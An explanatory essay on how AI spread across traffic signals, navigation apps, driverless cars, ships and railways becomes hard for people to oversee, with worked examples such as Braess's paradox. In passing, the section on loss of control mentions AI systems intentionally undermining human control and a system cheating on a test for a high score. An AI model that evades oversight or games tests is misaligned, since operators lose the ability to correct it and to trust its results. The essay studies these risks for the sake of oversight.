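# Distributed AI in Traffic, Shipping and Rail, and Why It Becomes Hard to Control

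## What control means when AI is spread through infrastructure

AI systems now make decisions or advise on them in road traffic, on ships and in rail operations. Different companies and public bodies own these systems, many copies run at once, and their makers can change them remotely after installation. Even if each machine works, it may be unclear whether anybody controls what the machines do together, and this question already arises at a single road junction.

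Suppose a water main bursts at half past five and closes one lane of a main road. At the next junction, an adaptive signal, which sets its own timings from detectors in the road surface, measures the growing queue and lengthens the green phase for the main road. A navigation app estimates from drivers' phones that traffic on the main road is slow and sends several hundred drivers down a residential street that leads to the same junction. The signal now measures a queue on the residential street and shifts green time there. That makes the street faster, so the app recommends it to more drivers. A driverless car at the head of that queue gets a green light, detects stationary traffic across its path, and stays where it is, blocking the cars behind it, including an ambulance.

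All three machines in this invented scene are working. The signal is shortening queues, the app is saving its users time, and the car is avoiding a collision. A traffic engineer in the city's control room can see the signal's timings and change them, but cannot see which route the app will recommend next and has no authority over the company that runs it. To learn why the car is not moving, the engineer would have to telephone its operator. Somebody is in charge of each machine, but it is much less clear that anybody is in charge of the junction.

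### Infrastructure and its controllers

Critical infrastructure means systems such as transport, power and communications whose failure would endanger people or essential services. Some legal definitions are stricter than others. The EU definition, reproduced in the *Critical infrastructure* entry from ERA, the EU's rail agency, covers any asset, or part of one, that an essential service needs. The American statute, published on the US government site GovInfo, requires that losing the system would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. One junction would be unlikely to meet the American definition, and one car would probably meet neither. A city's whole signal network might meet both, and so might forty thousand cars with the same software if they all stopped in the road together. Whether a component is critical therefore depends partly on how many others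 behave the same way at the same time.

Operational technology is the computing that runs physical equipment, such as signals, points, cranes and engines. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, wrote guidance with seven partner bodies on putting AI into such equipment. They list automated traffic flow among the systems that can harm people. By their definition, a traffic signal is operational technology. A navigation app probably isn't, because it runs no equipment, even though its advice also directs traffic.

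Equipment of this kind works in a control loop, which repeatedly measures, decides and acts for as long as the machine is on. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes sensors sending measurements to a controller, which works out a command from its set points (the values it has to hold). Actuators such as valves or switches carry out the command, disturbances then change the measurements, and the cycle starts again. The trouble at the junction comes from a second loop, the app's, which acts on the same traffic. Each loop responds to the other's effects as it would to any outside disturbance.

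Distributed AI means many AI components, in different places or organisations, whose separate decisions together determine how a larger system behaves. A research field has had the same name since the 1970s. Researchers in it usually gave their programs a common goal and a way to cooperate, but the signal, the app and the car have neither.

A central AI with many screens is a different arrangement. A navigation company may run a single routing model in a data centre and show the results on a million phones. The model is one decision procedure with one owner, who can correct it or switch it off in one place. At the junction, it is just one component among several. A driverless fleet is a less clear case, because the cars may all run the same software, yet each decides from its own cameras and must keep deciding if the network fails. The maker controls the software but may be unable to do anything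 about one particular car in the next two seconds.

Ordinary fixed-rule automation also differs in that an engineer wrote its rules, so anyone who has the plan for a fixed-time traffic signal can work out what the lights will show at 17:42. CISA and ASD's ACSC count such hand-written logic as a kind of AI, but they aim their guidance at machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of written rules. They warn that a machine-learning model can lose accuracy on data unlike its training data, and that its errors may be hard to diagnose. The boundary is not sharp for adaptive signals, which may run either a learned model or an optimisation rule that an engineer can read. Two readable rules can also interact badly, so part of the case against distributed AI would still hold even if no component used machine learning.

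### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry before any of these machines existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but argued that they may understand it too late. If a machine works faster than its owner can think, it may finish the task before the owner understands what it was doing, and criticism can then no longer change the result. As evidence, he cited programs that learned to play checkers and could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

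Wiener also saw that the power to intervene is not enough. A patient with ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine can have a working switch and still be in trouble, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In Wiener's other example, a bottle factory set to maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory happens in milliseconds, but the owner is harmed because production and his knowledge of it move at different paces. Wiener thought such differences cause trouble whichever side is slower.

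Wiener's article is weak evidence, because it is an argument whose examples come from board games, fables and medicine. Fast systems can also be controlled if the safeguards are automatic, as a fuse is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI failures spread, note that automatic limits can act on a warning signal before any person understands the cause. Wiener's difficulty remains wherever a person has to judge the situation first. He was also writing about machines with one owner. The man with the bottle factory can stop the line once he knows the facts, but the engineer at the junction could only telephone someone else, because the machines there don't all have the same owner.

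### The parts of control

Control is the ability of a responsible person or body to see what a system is doing, understand it well enough to judge it, and change or stop it in time. This requires information, understanding, time, authority and means. Several lists in the literature overlap with this one. Sienicki and Sienicki say a human reviewer needs evidence fit for the purpose, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in and a way to change the result, and that approval without these is largely a formality.

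Safety engineers distinguish having information about a process from understanding how it responds. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies their methods to machine learning, lists four conditions for any controller: a goal, a set of available actions, real-time information about the process, and a model of how the process responds. A control room with forty camera feeds has plenty of information, but if nobody there knows how the app reacts to a longer green phase, the staff have no model, and a correction that looks sensible may lengthen the queue.

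The authority to direct traffic and the means to do it may also belong to different parties. The city may have a legal right to order vehicles off a street but no way to get the order to them. The app's owner can redirect the traffic within minutes but has no standing to decide which street should carry it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "causal power" for the ability to make a real difference, and exclude cases where a person only seems to have it, such as a stop button that does not work. They also require the supervisor to have self-control and fitting intentions. Their example is watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A supervisor who stops paying attention has, for practical purposes, also lost the information about what the fleet is doing.

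*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more widely, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry, so he lacks control in this sense. The definition is useful because it ties control to somebody in particular, at a particular level. The engineer at the junction controls the signal but has lost control of the traffic. The drawback of the wider definition is that almost any disappointment can count as lost control, including a flood. The narrower definition is easier to inspect, because one can check who has each of its five parts. Someone who formally answers for a system but lacks one of those parts is in a capability gap.

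### What does not count as losing control

A traffic signal that times its phases badly every evening is performing poorly, but it is still under control if an engineer can see the problem and retime it by the next day. A system can also perform well for years while the last people able to change it retire, and nobody may notice the loss of control until the system needs to be changed.

Official definitions disagree about what counts as losing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two, both written for general-purpose AI. The EU's code of practice covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that a system be outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of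 Control Playbook* (2025) describes a case that would meet only the EU's definition. An AI system cheats to get a high score on a test, so its user cannot reliably direct it, but the user easily regains control.

Neither wording mentions time, which is a serious omission for infrastructure. A blocked street that reopens after three hours had a clear path to recovery the whole time, but an ambulance that needed the street during those hours could not get through. The definition of control therefore includes the words "in time".

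The claim that distributed AI becomes hard to control does not depend on sabotage. If an intruder seizes the signals, someone can still see, judge and command them, but it is the wrong person. Attacks are relevant to the claim in one way, because they can reveal how many machines a single command reaches.

The claim also holds for AI that does not resist its operators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss. Accidental loss includes dependence so deep that people can no longer agree to switch a system off, and groups of AI systems that interact too fast for anyone to intervene. Accidental loss calls for something like a circuit breaker, while adversarial loss calls for an escalating response. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that people can lose control without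 any AI gaining it, as in the scene at the junction.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that distributed AI becomes hard to control rests on five premises.

1. Nobody can read the joint behaviour of many controllers off the behaviour of each one.
2. The machines share faults, so one error or outage can reach many of them at once.
3. The system keeps changing after its owner or a regulator has approved it.
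4. The people who supervise it lack the capacity to judge and correct it.
5. The operator cannot easily stop it or put something else in its place.

If the premise about joint behaviour holds, the whole system may be hard to understand even when its parts are not. Barrett and colleagues observe that layered control systems with AI in them can create risk even when every component behaves exactly as intended, as happens at the junction. Information about problems may also be hard to get. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that signs of trouble may appear only in the aggregate or be scattered across components. Someone who collects the aggregate data may still predict the whole system's behaviour quite well, so it matters who is able to collect them.

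Shared faults use up time and resources, because staff who can rescue three stranded vehicles cannot rescue three hundred. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between a common weakness that makes several services fail under similar conditions and a disruption in one service that brings down the next, so simultaneous failures don't prove a cascade. Evidence on how failures spread from one system to another is scarce. *SoK*, a review of advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), included 226 sources. Of these, 157 addressed new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 addressed this spread.

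Changes after approval put earlier knowledge of an AI system out of date. Updates are the obvious cause, but a model can also drift without one when the conditions it measures stop resembling its training data. Sienicki and Sienicki express the condition as an inequality in which the time between consequential changes is shorter than the time needed to assess them and respond. They add that this does not prove the safeguards have failed, since existing restrictions may cover the change and an owner can postpone it.

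CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. But Sterz and colleagues report mixed results from studies of human oversight. In some, operators missed errors or overrode correct outputs, while in others they caught the machine's mistakes.

People can stop a system safely when they can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without causing something worse. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that many settings meet these conditions, but they expect difficulty where several components contribute to the problem or an essential service depends on the system. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise infrastructure owners to specify in the contract when AI features can be disabled, to give the operator control over disabling them, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation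 or manual operation. If an operator has made these arrangements and practised using them, the fifth premise is probably false for that system.

Each of the five premises is a separate reason control is difficult, so disproving one weakens the conclusion without refuting it. A port with excellent supervisors may still be unable to replace its crane software, and a railway that can stop every train safely may still not understand why its timetable keeps failing. Each premise is also a matter of degree and may hold in one kind of transport but not another.

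An obvious objection to the whole argument is that road traffic was distributed long before anyone put AI into it. Millions of drivers decide for themselves, no authority can see their intentions, and nobody has a switch that stops them all. Chin and colleagues themselves say that the potential for losing control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. The argument therefore has to show that distributed AI is harder to control than what it replaces, not just that control over it is imperfect. The premises about shared faults and change after approval look like the best candidates for a real difference, because human drivers make mistakes at different moments and for different reasons, and no company can change how they all drive overnight.

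The following sections test the premises one at a time on roads, at sea and on railways. They then apply the same tests to systems that sort job applicants, price loans and choose what people see online. Wrong decisions by these systems may be harder to notice because they don't block streets.

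## Where AI makes decisions on roads, at sea and on railways

Transport software makes decisions in three layers. Fixed safety logic blocks dangerous combinations, such as green lights for two crossing streams of traffic. Optimisation chooses among the remaining options, for instance how many seconds of green each street gets. Advice goes to a person, who is supposed to decide. The layer a model works in limits the damage it can do. A bad model that only divides up green time causes queues, but it can cause a collision if there is no safety logic beneath it.

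By late 2026, machine learning was used for optimisation and advice on roads, at sea and on railways, mostly on a modest scale. It had barely changed the fixed logic that protects road junctions and railway tracks. Driverless cars are the big exception, because their software steers and brakes.

### Traffic signals

American signal cabinets contain a separate device that checks the signals' outputs. Econolite's *MMU2-16E Datasheet* (2021) describes one such monitor, which detects conflicting signals and faulty voltages. The *Traffic Signals Manual* of the Texas transport department (TxDOT) calls for flashing red in every direction when the monitor detects a malfunction. Flashing red is the junction's fallback state, which it enters when it cannot continue normally. The monitor works the same way however the timings were set, so a neural network that sets them can delay drivers but should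 not be able to give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at once.

Cities control traffic signals in several ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) distinguishes fixed-time signals from actuated signals, which use hand-written rules to extend or end a green light when detectors register vehicles. Adaptive signals continually recalculate the timing plan itself.

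SCOOT, a British system from the 1980s, is an adaptive system of the older, rule-based kind. DETR's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet from the UK transport department, explains how it gets from detector counts to green times. A wire loop in the road, usually at the upstream end of a street, detects each passing vehicle. A central computer builds these detections into a profile of arrivals over the signal cycle, which is the time the lights take to run through all their stages once. From the profile it predicts delays and stops, and then it tests small changes:

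- At every change of stage, it decides whether to switch earlier, later or as planned, and moves the switch by one to four seconds.
- Once per cycle, it may shift a junction's timings by four seconds relative to its neighbours, so that cars released by one green arrive at the next.
- Every five minutes, or every two and a half when cycle times are rising fast, it can change the cycle length of a whole group of junctions by 4, 8 or 16 seconds. It aims to keep the most heavily loaded junction at 90% saturation.

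Saturation is the share of the available green time that the traffic needs. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour arrive at a light that would let through 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds, if it were always green. In a 90-second cycle, 15 vehicles arrive and need 30 seconds of green. If the green lasts 30 seconds, saturation is 100%, and one slow lorry would leave a queue for the next cycle. Extending the green to about 33 seconds lowers saturation to 90%.

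The steps are small to avoid disrupting traffic. According to DETR, an earlier generation of systems generated whole new plans from current counts, and the frequent plan changes caused so much disruption that switching plans by time of day worked better. Small steps also make the system slower to respond. If only the end of a green moves, adding 20 seconds takes at least five cycles, or seven and a half minutes at 90 seconds each, although later versions relaxed the limits. DETR estimated that SCOOT cuts delay by about 12% against up-to-date fixed timings, and by 20% against typical ones, because fixed plans become outdated as traffic patterns change.

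The signal-control system SCOOT is used in more than 350 towns and cities, according to its maker's own page (TRL Software, *SCOOT*), and its current version adds AI that predicts congestion. The Australian system SCATS, which dates from 1975, is used at more than 65,000 intersections in 218 cities, according to Transport for NSW's *Who We Are*. The largest deployments of "smart" signals therefore grew out of rule-based software that is decades old.

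Surtrac, a later system from Carnegie Mellon University, moves the decision from a central computer to the junction. *Coping with Real World Challenges in Real Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes how a scheduler at each junction keeps a timetable of green phases that minimises the total delay of the vehicles passing through. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) model the junction as a single factory machine and groups of approaching cars as its jobs, with the scheduler recomputing the timetable second by second.

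Suppose ten cars that need 20 seconds of green arrive at the same time as three cars on the cross street that need 6 seconds, and switching takes 5 seconds. If the ten go first, each of the three waits 25 seconds, a total delay of 75 vehicle-seconds. If the three go first, each of the ten waits 11 seconds, a total of 110. The scheduler therefore serves the ten first. An engineer can follow this reasoning too, at least for one junction. *Schedule-Driven Coordination for Real-Time Traffic Network Control*, by Xie, Smith and Barlow, addresses the harder problem of linking many such schedulers.

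Learned controllers replace the readable rule with a policy that a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) trained one on traffic profiles from real roads, and it clearly beat both fixed-time and vehicle-actuated control. But the test simulated only one junction, without its neighbours. Including actuated control did make the comparison stronger. *Evaluating the Robustness* criticises many studies for comparing learned controllers mainly with fixed-time signals, although actuated control is the norm in practice, and for training and testing them on much the same traffic.

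Some AI traffic signals now operate on real roads. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a system at 19 junctions in the city's Haidian district that extends green lights by 1 to 15 seconds as queues build. At 13 of these junctions, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. The article gives no figures for similar junctions without the system, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the AI. The system is also far smaller than SCATS, which covers 65,000 junctions.

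### Navigation apps and driverless cars

Navigation apps only give advice, since drivers are free to ignore the route. Cities can also get advice based on the apps' phone data. In São Paulo, Google's Green Light project uses Maps data to suggest changes of a few seconds to traffic-light timings. Veja's *Google leva IA aos semáforos de São Paulo para tentar reduzir trânsito* reports that engineers at the city's traffic company assess the suggestions and decide which to apply. The project had covered 83 junctions elsewhere in Brazil before it reached São Paulo, which has about 6,000 junctions with traffic lights.

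A driverless car has no such person between the software and the road. It perceives, plans and brakes by itself, and although staff may advise it remotely, nobody approves each manoeuvre. An accident in May 2026 shows how much judgement this leaves to the software. A police officer was directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped as instructed. Cross-traffic then hid the officer for a moment, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which draws on the recall filing. No conflict monitor covers this case, because the signal cabinet contains no rule telling a car to keep obeying an officer it can no longer see.

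The same recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's entire fleet. The company reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Baidu (2026) reported that its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October and driven about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter.

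These fleets are small compared with the number of human drivers, but each car is used heavily. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites a regulator's data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove. The fleets are concentrated in certain cities, so they may affect a particular district much more than a national total suggests.

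### Ships and ports

Safety at sea depends on the 1972 collision regulations and the people who apply them. Ships have nothing like a conflict monitor, so no device prevents two captains from steering toward the same patch of water.

The regulations rely throughout on the seafarer's judgement of what the situation requires. They require a proper lookout by sight and hearing, a safe speed for the conditions, and positive action in ample time to avoid a collision, but give no number for any of these. When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must normally keep clear, and the other must hold its course and speed. However, the second ship may act once it becomes apparent that the first is not taking the required action, and must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone. The regulations also require the precautions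 called for by the ordinary practice of seamen, and permit a departure from the rules to escape immediate danger.

Software is good at the geometry of avoiding collisions. Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another, four nautical miles to the east and four to the north of it, is heading west at the same speed. The north-south and east-west distances between them each shrink at 12 knots, so they will collide in 20 minutes. The first ship must keep clear because the other is to starboard. If it immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard, the closest approach becomes about one and a half nautical miles. Ordinary marine radar has made such calculations for decades without machine learning.

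Whether a mile and a half is enough depends on the visibility, how the ships handle, and what else is nearby. A fishing boat two miles to starboard could make the same turn a mistake. Newer collision-avoidance systems use learned image recognition to find vessels that radar misses, and propose a manoeuvre. On most ships that carry them, the proposal is still advice to an officer on the bridge.

On a few ships, software does more than advise the crew. In 2022 the gas carrier *Prism Courage* sailed from the United States to South Korea with software from Avikus, an HD Hyundai company, navigating for about half the voyage. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, built to sail without a crew eventually, began commercial service the same year with a crew on board. In December 2025 the Japanese passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* started commercial sailings under autonomous navigation,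 also with a crew. These cases show that software can steer in real traffic, but they are much weaker evidence that it can replace a seafarer's judgement, because a seafarer was there to correct it.

Remote operations centres move some of that judgement ashore, where staff monitor a ship's cameras, radar and engine data. They may advise a ship that keeps steering itself, which is called remote assistance, or steer it directly. Direct steering fails if the radio link fails, so the ship still needs its own fallback state, and stopping in a busy channel may not be safe.

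Ports automated earlier and more thoroughly than ships, largely because a terminal can keep people out. Rotterdam has had driverless container vehicles since 1993. They follow known paths in a closed area, and conventional control software keeps them apart. AI can instead be used to optimise operations, such as by predicting when a lorry will arrive or choosing where to stack a container so that a crane need not move it twice. A bad choice wastes time and money, but as long as the barriers work, it shouldn't send a vehicle to where a person is standing.

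### Railways

Railways describe automation by who or what runs the train, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Grade | Who or what runs the train |
|---|---|
| 0 | A driver runs the train by sight, without automatic protection |
| 1 | A driver runs the train, and a protection system brakes if it goes too fast or passes its limit |
| 2 | The system drives and stops the train between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the line and can take over |
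| 3 | The train runs without a driver, but an attendant on board handles the doors and emergencies |
| 4 | The train runs with no staff on board |

Automatic train operation controls a train's acceleration, coasting and braking. A high grade of automation does not necessarily involve much AI. The metro in Lille, France, has run without drivers since 1983, long before modern machine learning. This is possible because its track is closed to other traffic and its control system monitors where the trains are. Running trains without a person in the cab is harder on an ordinary main line, which has level crossings, animals and many kinds of train.

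Every grade of automation above sight driving relies on the interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting routes. When a dispatcher (the person who directs trains over an area) or a computer requests a route, the interlocking checks that the points (the movable rails that send a train left or right) are correctly set and locked, that the track ahead is empty, and that no conflicting route is set. It clears the signal only if every check passes, whether the request came from a dispatcher or an AI. It then keeps the route locked until the train has passed or staff have safely cancelled the movement.

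Engineers keep this logic fixed so that they can prove how it will behave. A station with 40 true-or-false conditions has about 1.1 trillion combinations, too many to try one at a time, but proof software can rule out whole groups at once and establish that no reachable combination clears two conflicting signals. Testing alone could not give the same assurance. The most demanding European safety level requires a function to have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. To show that rate with 95% confidence by observation alone, an engineer would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years at one installation. A learned model would not allow such a simple proof, and engineers would have to start counting failure-free hours again after each retraining.

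Even a proved interlocking depends on the equipment around it. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire left over from signalling work kept a signal from turning red, and 35 people died.

Railways are exploring the use of AI in dispatching. When a train breaks down, dispatchers change the speeds, paths and platforms of other trains. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the Swiss and German railways, notes that a local change can affect traffic across the network and hours later, while an emergency may leave only minutes to decide. The paper describes two arrangements. In one, AI detects the problem, decides on a new plan and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, the AI and the dispatcher both propose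 solutions and check each other's. The paper adds that there are still few real-world examples of systems in which people and AI learn from each other.

Much of the research uses Flatland, an open-source simulator that Swiss Federal Railways helped to create. It represents a railway as a grid of squares, each with room for one train. At every step, a program tells each train to go on, turn or stop. Some trains break down at random, and the aim is to get them all to their destinations on time. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) uses Flatland as the railway setting for training AI agents in a European research project. Flatland does not let two trains enter the same square, so a bad policy leaves trains blocking each other instead of crashing. In effect, it assumes a working interlocking and tests only the dispatching. Even at dispatching,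 reinforcement learning has not always performed best. The team that won Flatland's 2020 competition used a search-based planning method.

Some designs would keep the same division in future railways. *On Some Aspects of Distributed Control Logic in Intelligent Railways* (2026) proposes a fast controller that responds in milliseconds to stop trains and prevent collisions, and a slower one that uses AI to optimise speeds and timetables. The slower controller would also send policies to the fast one and manage its machine-learning models, so the two would not be fully separate. The division therefore protects trains only if the fast controller can reject unsafe policies.

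### When advice becomes control

In 2026, "AI in infrastructure" is largely advice or conventional automation. SCATS, the Lille metro and Rotterdam's first driverless vehicles involve little or no machine learning, Green Light sends suggestions to engineers, and most ships have an officer on the bridge. Counting every adaptive signal as a learned system overstates the number of learned systems by a factor of thousands.

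The objection is weaker where it relies on the word "advice", because advice leaves control with a person only if that person has time to check it and an independent way of doing so. For power grids, Mussi and colleagues use the "last time to decide", which is the time by which an action must take effect minus the time the action takes. The same calculation works for trains. If an express will reach a blocked junction at 8:10, and it takes four minutes to set another route and inform everyone concerned, the dispatcher must decide by 8:06. If the AI proposes a plan at 8:03, the dispatcher has three minutes to check it. That may be enough for a plan that holds one train, but if the plan reorders eleven trains on two lines and a proper check takes ten minutes, the dispatcher can only accept it or fall back on a rule of thumb. If the dispatcher accepts it, the software has made the decision,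 although it will be recorded as the dispatcher's.

The officer in the crossing example at sea is much better off, because twenty minutes is long enough to check the bearing, look out of the window and call the other ship, all without relying on the software that gave the advice. In a crowded strait the same officer might have two minutes, so the same product can act as an adviser in open water but come close to controlling the ship near a port.

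Beijing's system is at the far end of this range. The newspaper reports that it can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, which would give a human reviewer a quarter of a second for each. A person can set limits beforehand or study the results afterwards, but cannot choose among the plans as the system produces them.

Volume can have the same effect when nothing is urgent. Miovision (2026), a Canadian maker of traffic systems, announced software that finds junctions in need of new timings, generates the plans and lets an agency review and deploy them remotely "in only a few clicks". The company says agencies now often retime signals only every three to five years, at $3,000 to $5,000 per junction, so the software could save money and help drivers. Engineers keep their authority, and the software produces reports for them to validate. But if a city with 6,000 junctions received a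 new plan for each one every week, and each plan took ten minutes to check, the checking would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time engineers, and a city that bought the software to save labour is unlikely to hire them.

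## How many controllers together produce behaviour nobody designed

An engineer with time to check every timing plan would still be checking one junction at a time, and controllers tested separately often behave in surprising ways together. Some of the best-known surprises, though, are easy to calculate once somebody knows how the controllers affect one another. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the first premise, that nobody can predict the joint behaviour of many controllers from the behaviour of each one.

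Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and is not part of any component's design. It can occur even when every component works as specified. Examples include a traffic jam that forms without an obstacle and robotaxis blocking a street because each is waiting for another.

Emergent behaviour differs from a bug, where a component departs from its specification and an engineer can usually reproduce the fault with that component alone. It also differs from mere complexity, since a railway interlocking is very complex but does what its designers intended. Emergent behaviour can be predictable, and one can work out the most famous example in road traffic by hand.

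### Braess's paradox

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another every morning and choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow link, which takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it, and a wide link, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow link comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow link carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and everyone's trip takes 65 minutes.

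The city then builds a connecting road, so short that it takes no time, from the end of the northern narrow link to the start of the southern one. The first driver to try it uses both narrow links and arrives in 40 minutes, so others follow. A narrow link takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, and a wide link takes 45, so nobody has a reason to use a wide link. Everyone now drives both narrow links, and the trip takes 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from a mathematics lab in Heidelberg, confirms that no driver can save time by switching alone, because going back to an old route would take 85 minutes.

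Each driver picks the route that is fastest for himself and ignores the delay he causes others. When a narrow link carries 4,000 cars, one more car delays each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or 40 minutes in total. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the effect in 1968. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) stress in *The Braess Paradox* that it occurs only where users choose independently, without cooperating.

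A coordinator could bring the average down to 64.7 minutes, slightly better than 65, by sending exactly 500 drivers over the connecting road. But those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes while the other 3,500 would need 67.5, and any one of the 3,500 could save time by disobeying.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if the delay on every link grows linearly with traffic, then with independent route choices the average trip takes at most 4/3 as long as it would with the best possible coordination. In this network the ratio is 80 to 64.7, or about 1.24. Delay on real roads climbs more steeply as they fill up, and for the fourth-power formula that many traffic planners use, the bound is about 2.15.

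Navigation apps matter here because they tell drivers about shortcuts. Suppose only the app's users know about the connecting road, and everyone else stays evenly split between the old routes.

| App users | Trip with the app (minutes) | Trip without it (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
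| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

A trial with 500 users would succeed by almost any measure, since the users save 20 minutes and the average falls a little. The harm appears only when many more people use the app, though its code hasn't changed and its advice is still correct for each user. At every stage in the table, a driver without the app would gain by installing it.

Real cities have far more than two routes, and the evidence there is mixed. Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen modelled the Los Angeles road network in 2016 and found that wider use of routing apps reduced average travel times but moved traffic from motorways onto local roads in neighbouring towns. Some towns have complained about this. In 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through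 them. So the apps probably help drivers on average but add traffic for people who live along the shortcuts.

There is less evidence that real roads produce the full paradox. After fire closed a bridge in the French city of Rouen in 2012, the other bridges became busier, but the total number of cars crossing fell over the next two years. This could mean that the bridge had been attracting traffic, or that people gave up trips they wanted to make, and a count of cars is not enough to tell which.

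### Traffic jams without a cause

Stop-and-go waves can form even when drivers have no choice of route. In an experiment described in the press release *An accident?* (2008), the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres around and asked the drivers to keep a steady 30 km/h. There were no junctions, lane changes or obstacles. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small variations in speed grew as they passed from car to car, until some cars briefly stopped.

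Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, repeated the test on a 314-metre ring inside a baseball stadium, with 10 to 40 cars of the same model. On the second day, traffic flowed freely with 25 cars, and jams formed with 28 or more. In one session with 30 cars, the jam moved backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h, roughly as jams do on motorways. On the first day, speeds did not vary more as the researchers added cars, apparently because the drivers were extremely cautious. The researchers left most of that day's sessions out of their analysis. Jams therefore seem to depend on how people drive as well as how many cars there are.

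A slowdown grows as it passes back through traffic because each driver reacts late and then overcorrects. When a car slows, the driver behind takes a moment to react, and the gap shrinks. To restore the gap, that driver has to go slower than the car in front for a while. The next driver back then faces a slightly larger slowdown and does the same.

Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a change of speed shrinks as it travels back along the line, and string unstable if it grows. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from the 2018 model year, from two makes. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front without the driver's help. The team recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and approximated each system with a formula:

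acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car in front − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus t seconds of travel at the current speed. The number k₁ measures how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. If one ignores sensor delay, a line of identical cars damps every disturbance only if

k₁t² + 2k₂t ≥ 2

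For one of the sedans, the fitted values at the closest following distance were k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and t = 0.819, so the left side is about 0.59. At the longest following distance it is about 0.74, and k₂ would have to be nearly three times as large for the left side to reach 2. The team's own model also included sensor delay, which generally reduces string stability. Under that model, all seven cars were string unstable at both settings.

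To check the result, the researchers drove seven of those sedans in a line behind a lead car at 50 mph, all with cruise control on and set to follow closely. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each car behind it slowed by about 23% more than the one ahead, on average. The last car slowed by 25 mph, at which point its cruise control reached its minimum speed and returned control to the driver. The first following car would have slowed by about 7 mph instead of 6, and its driver probably noticed nothing odd.

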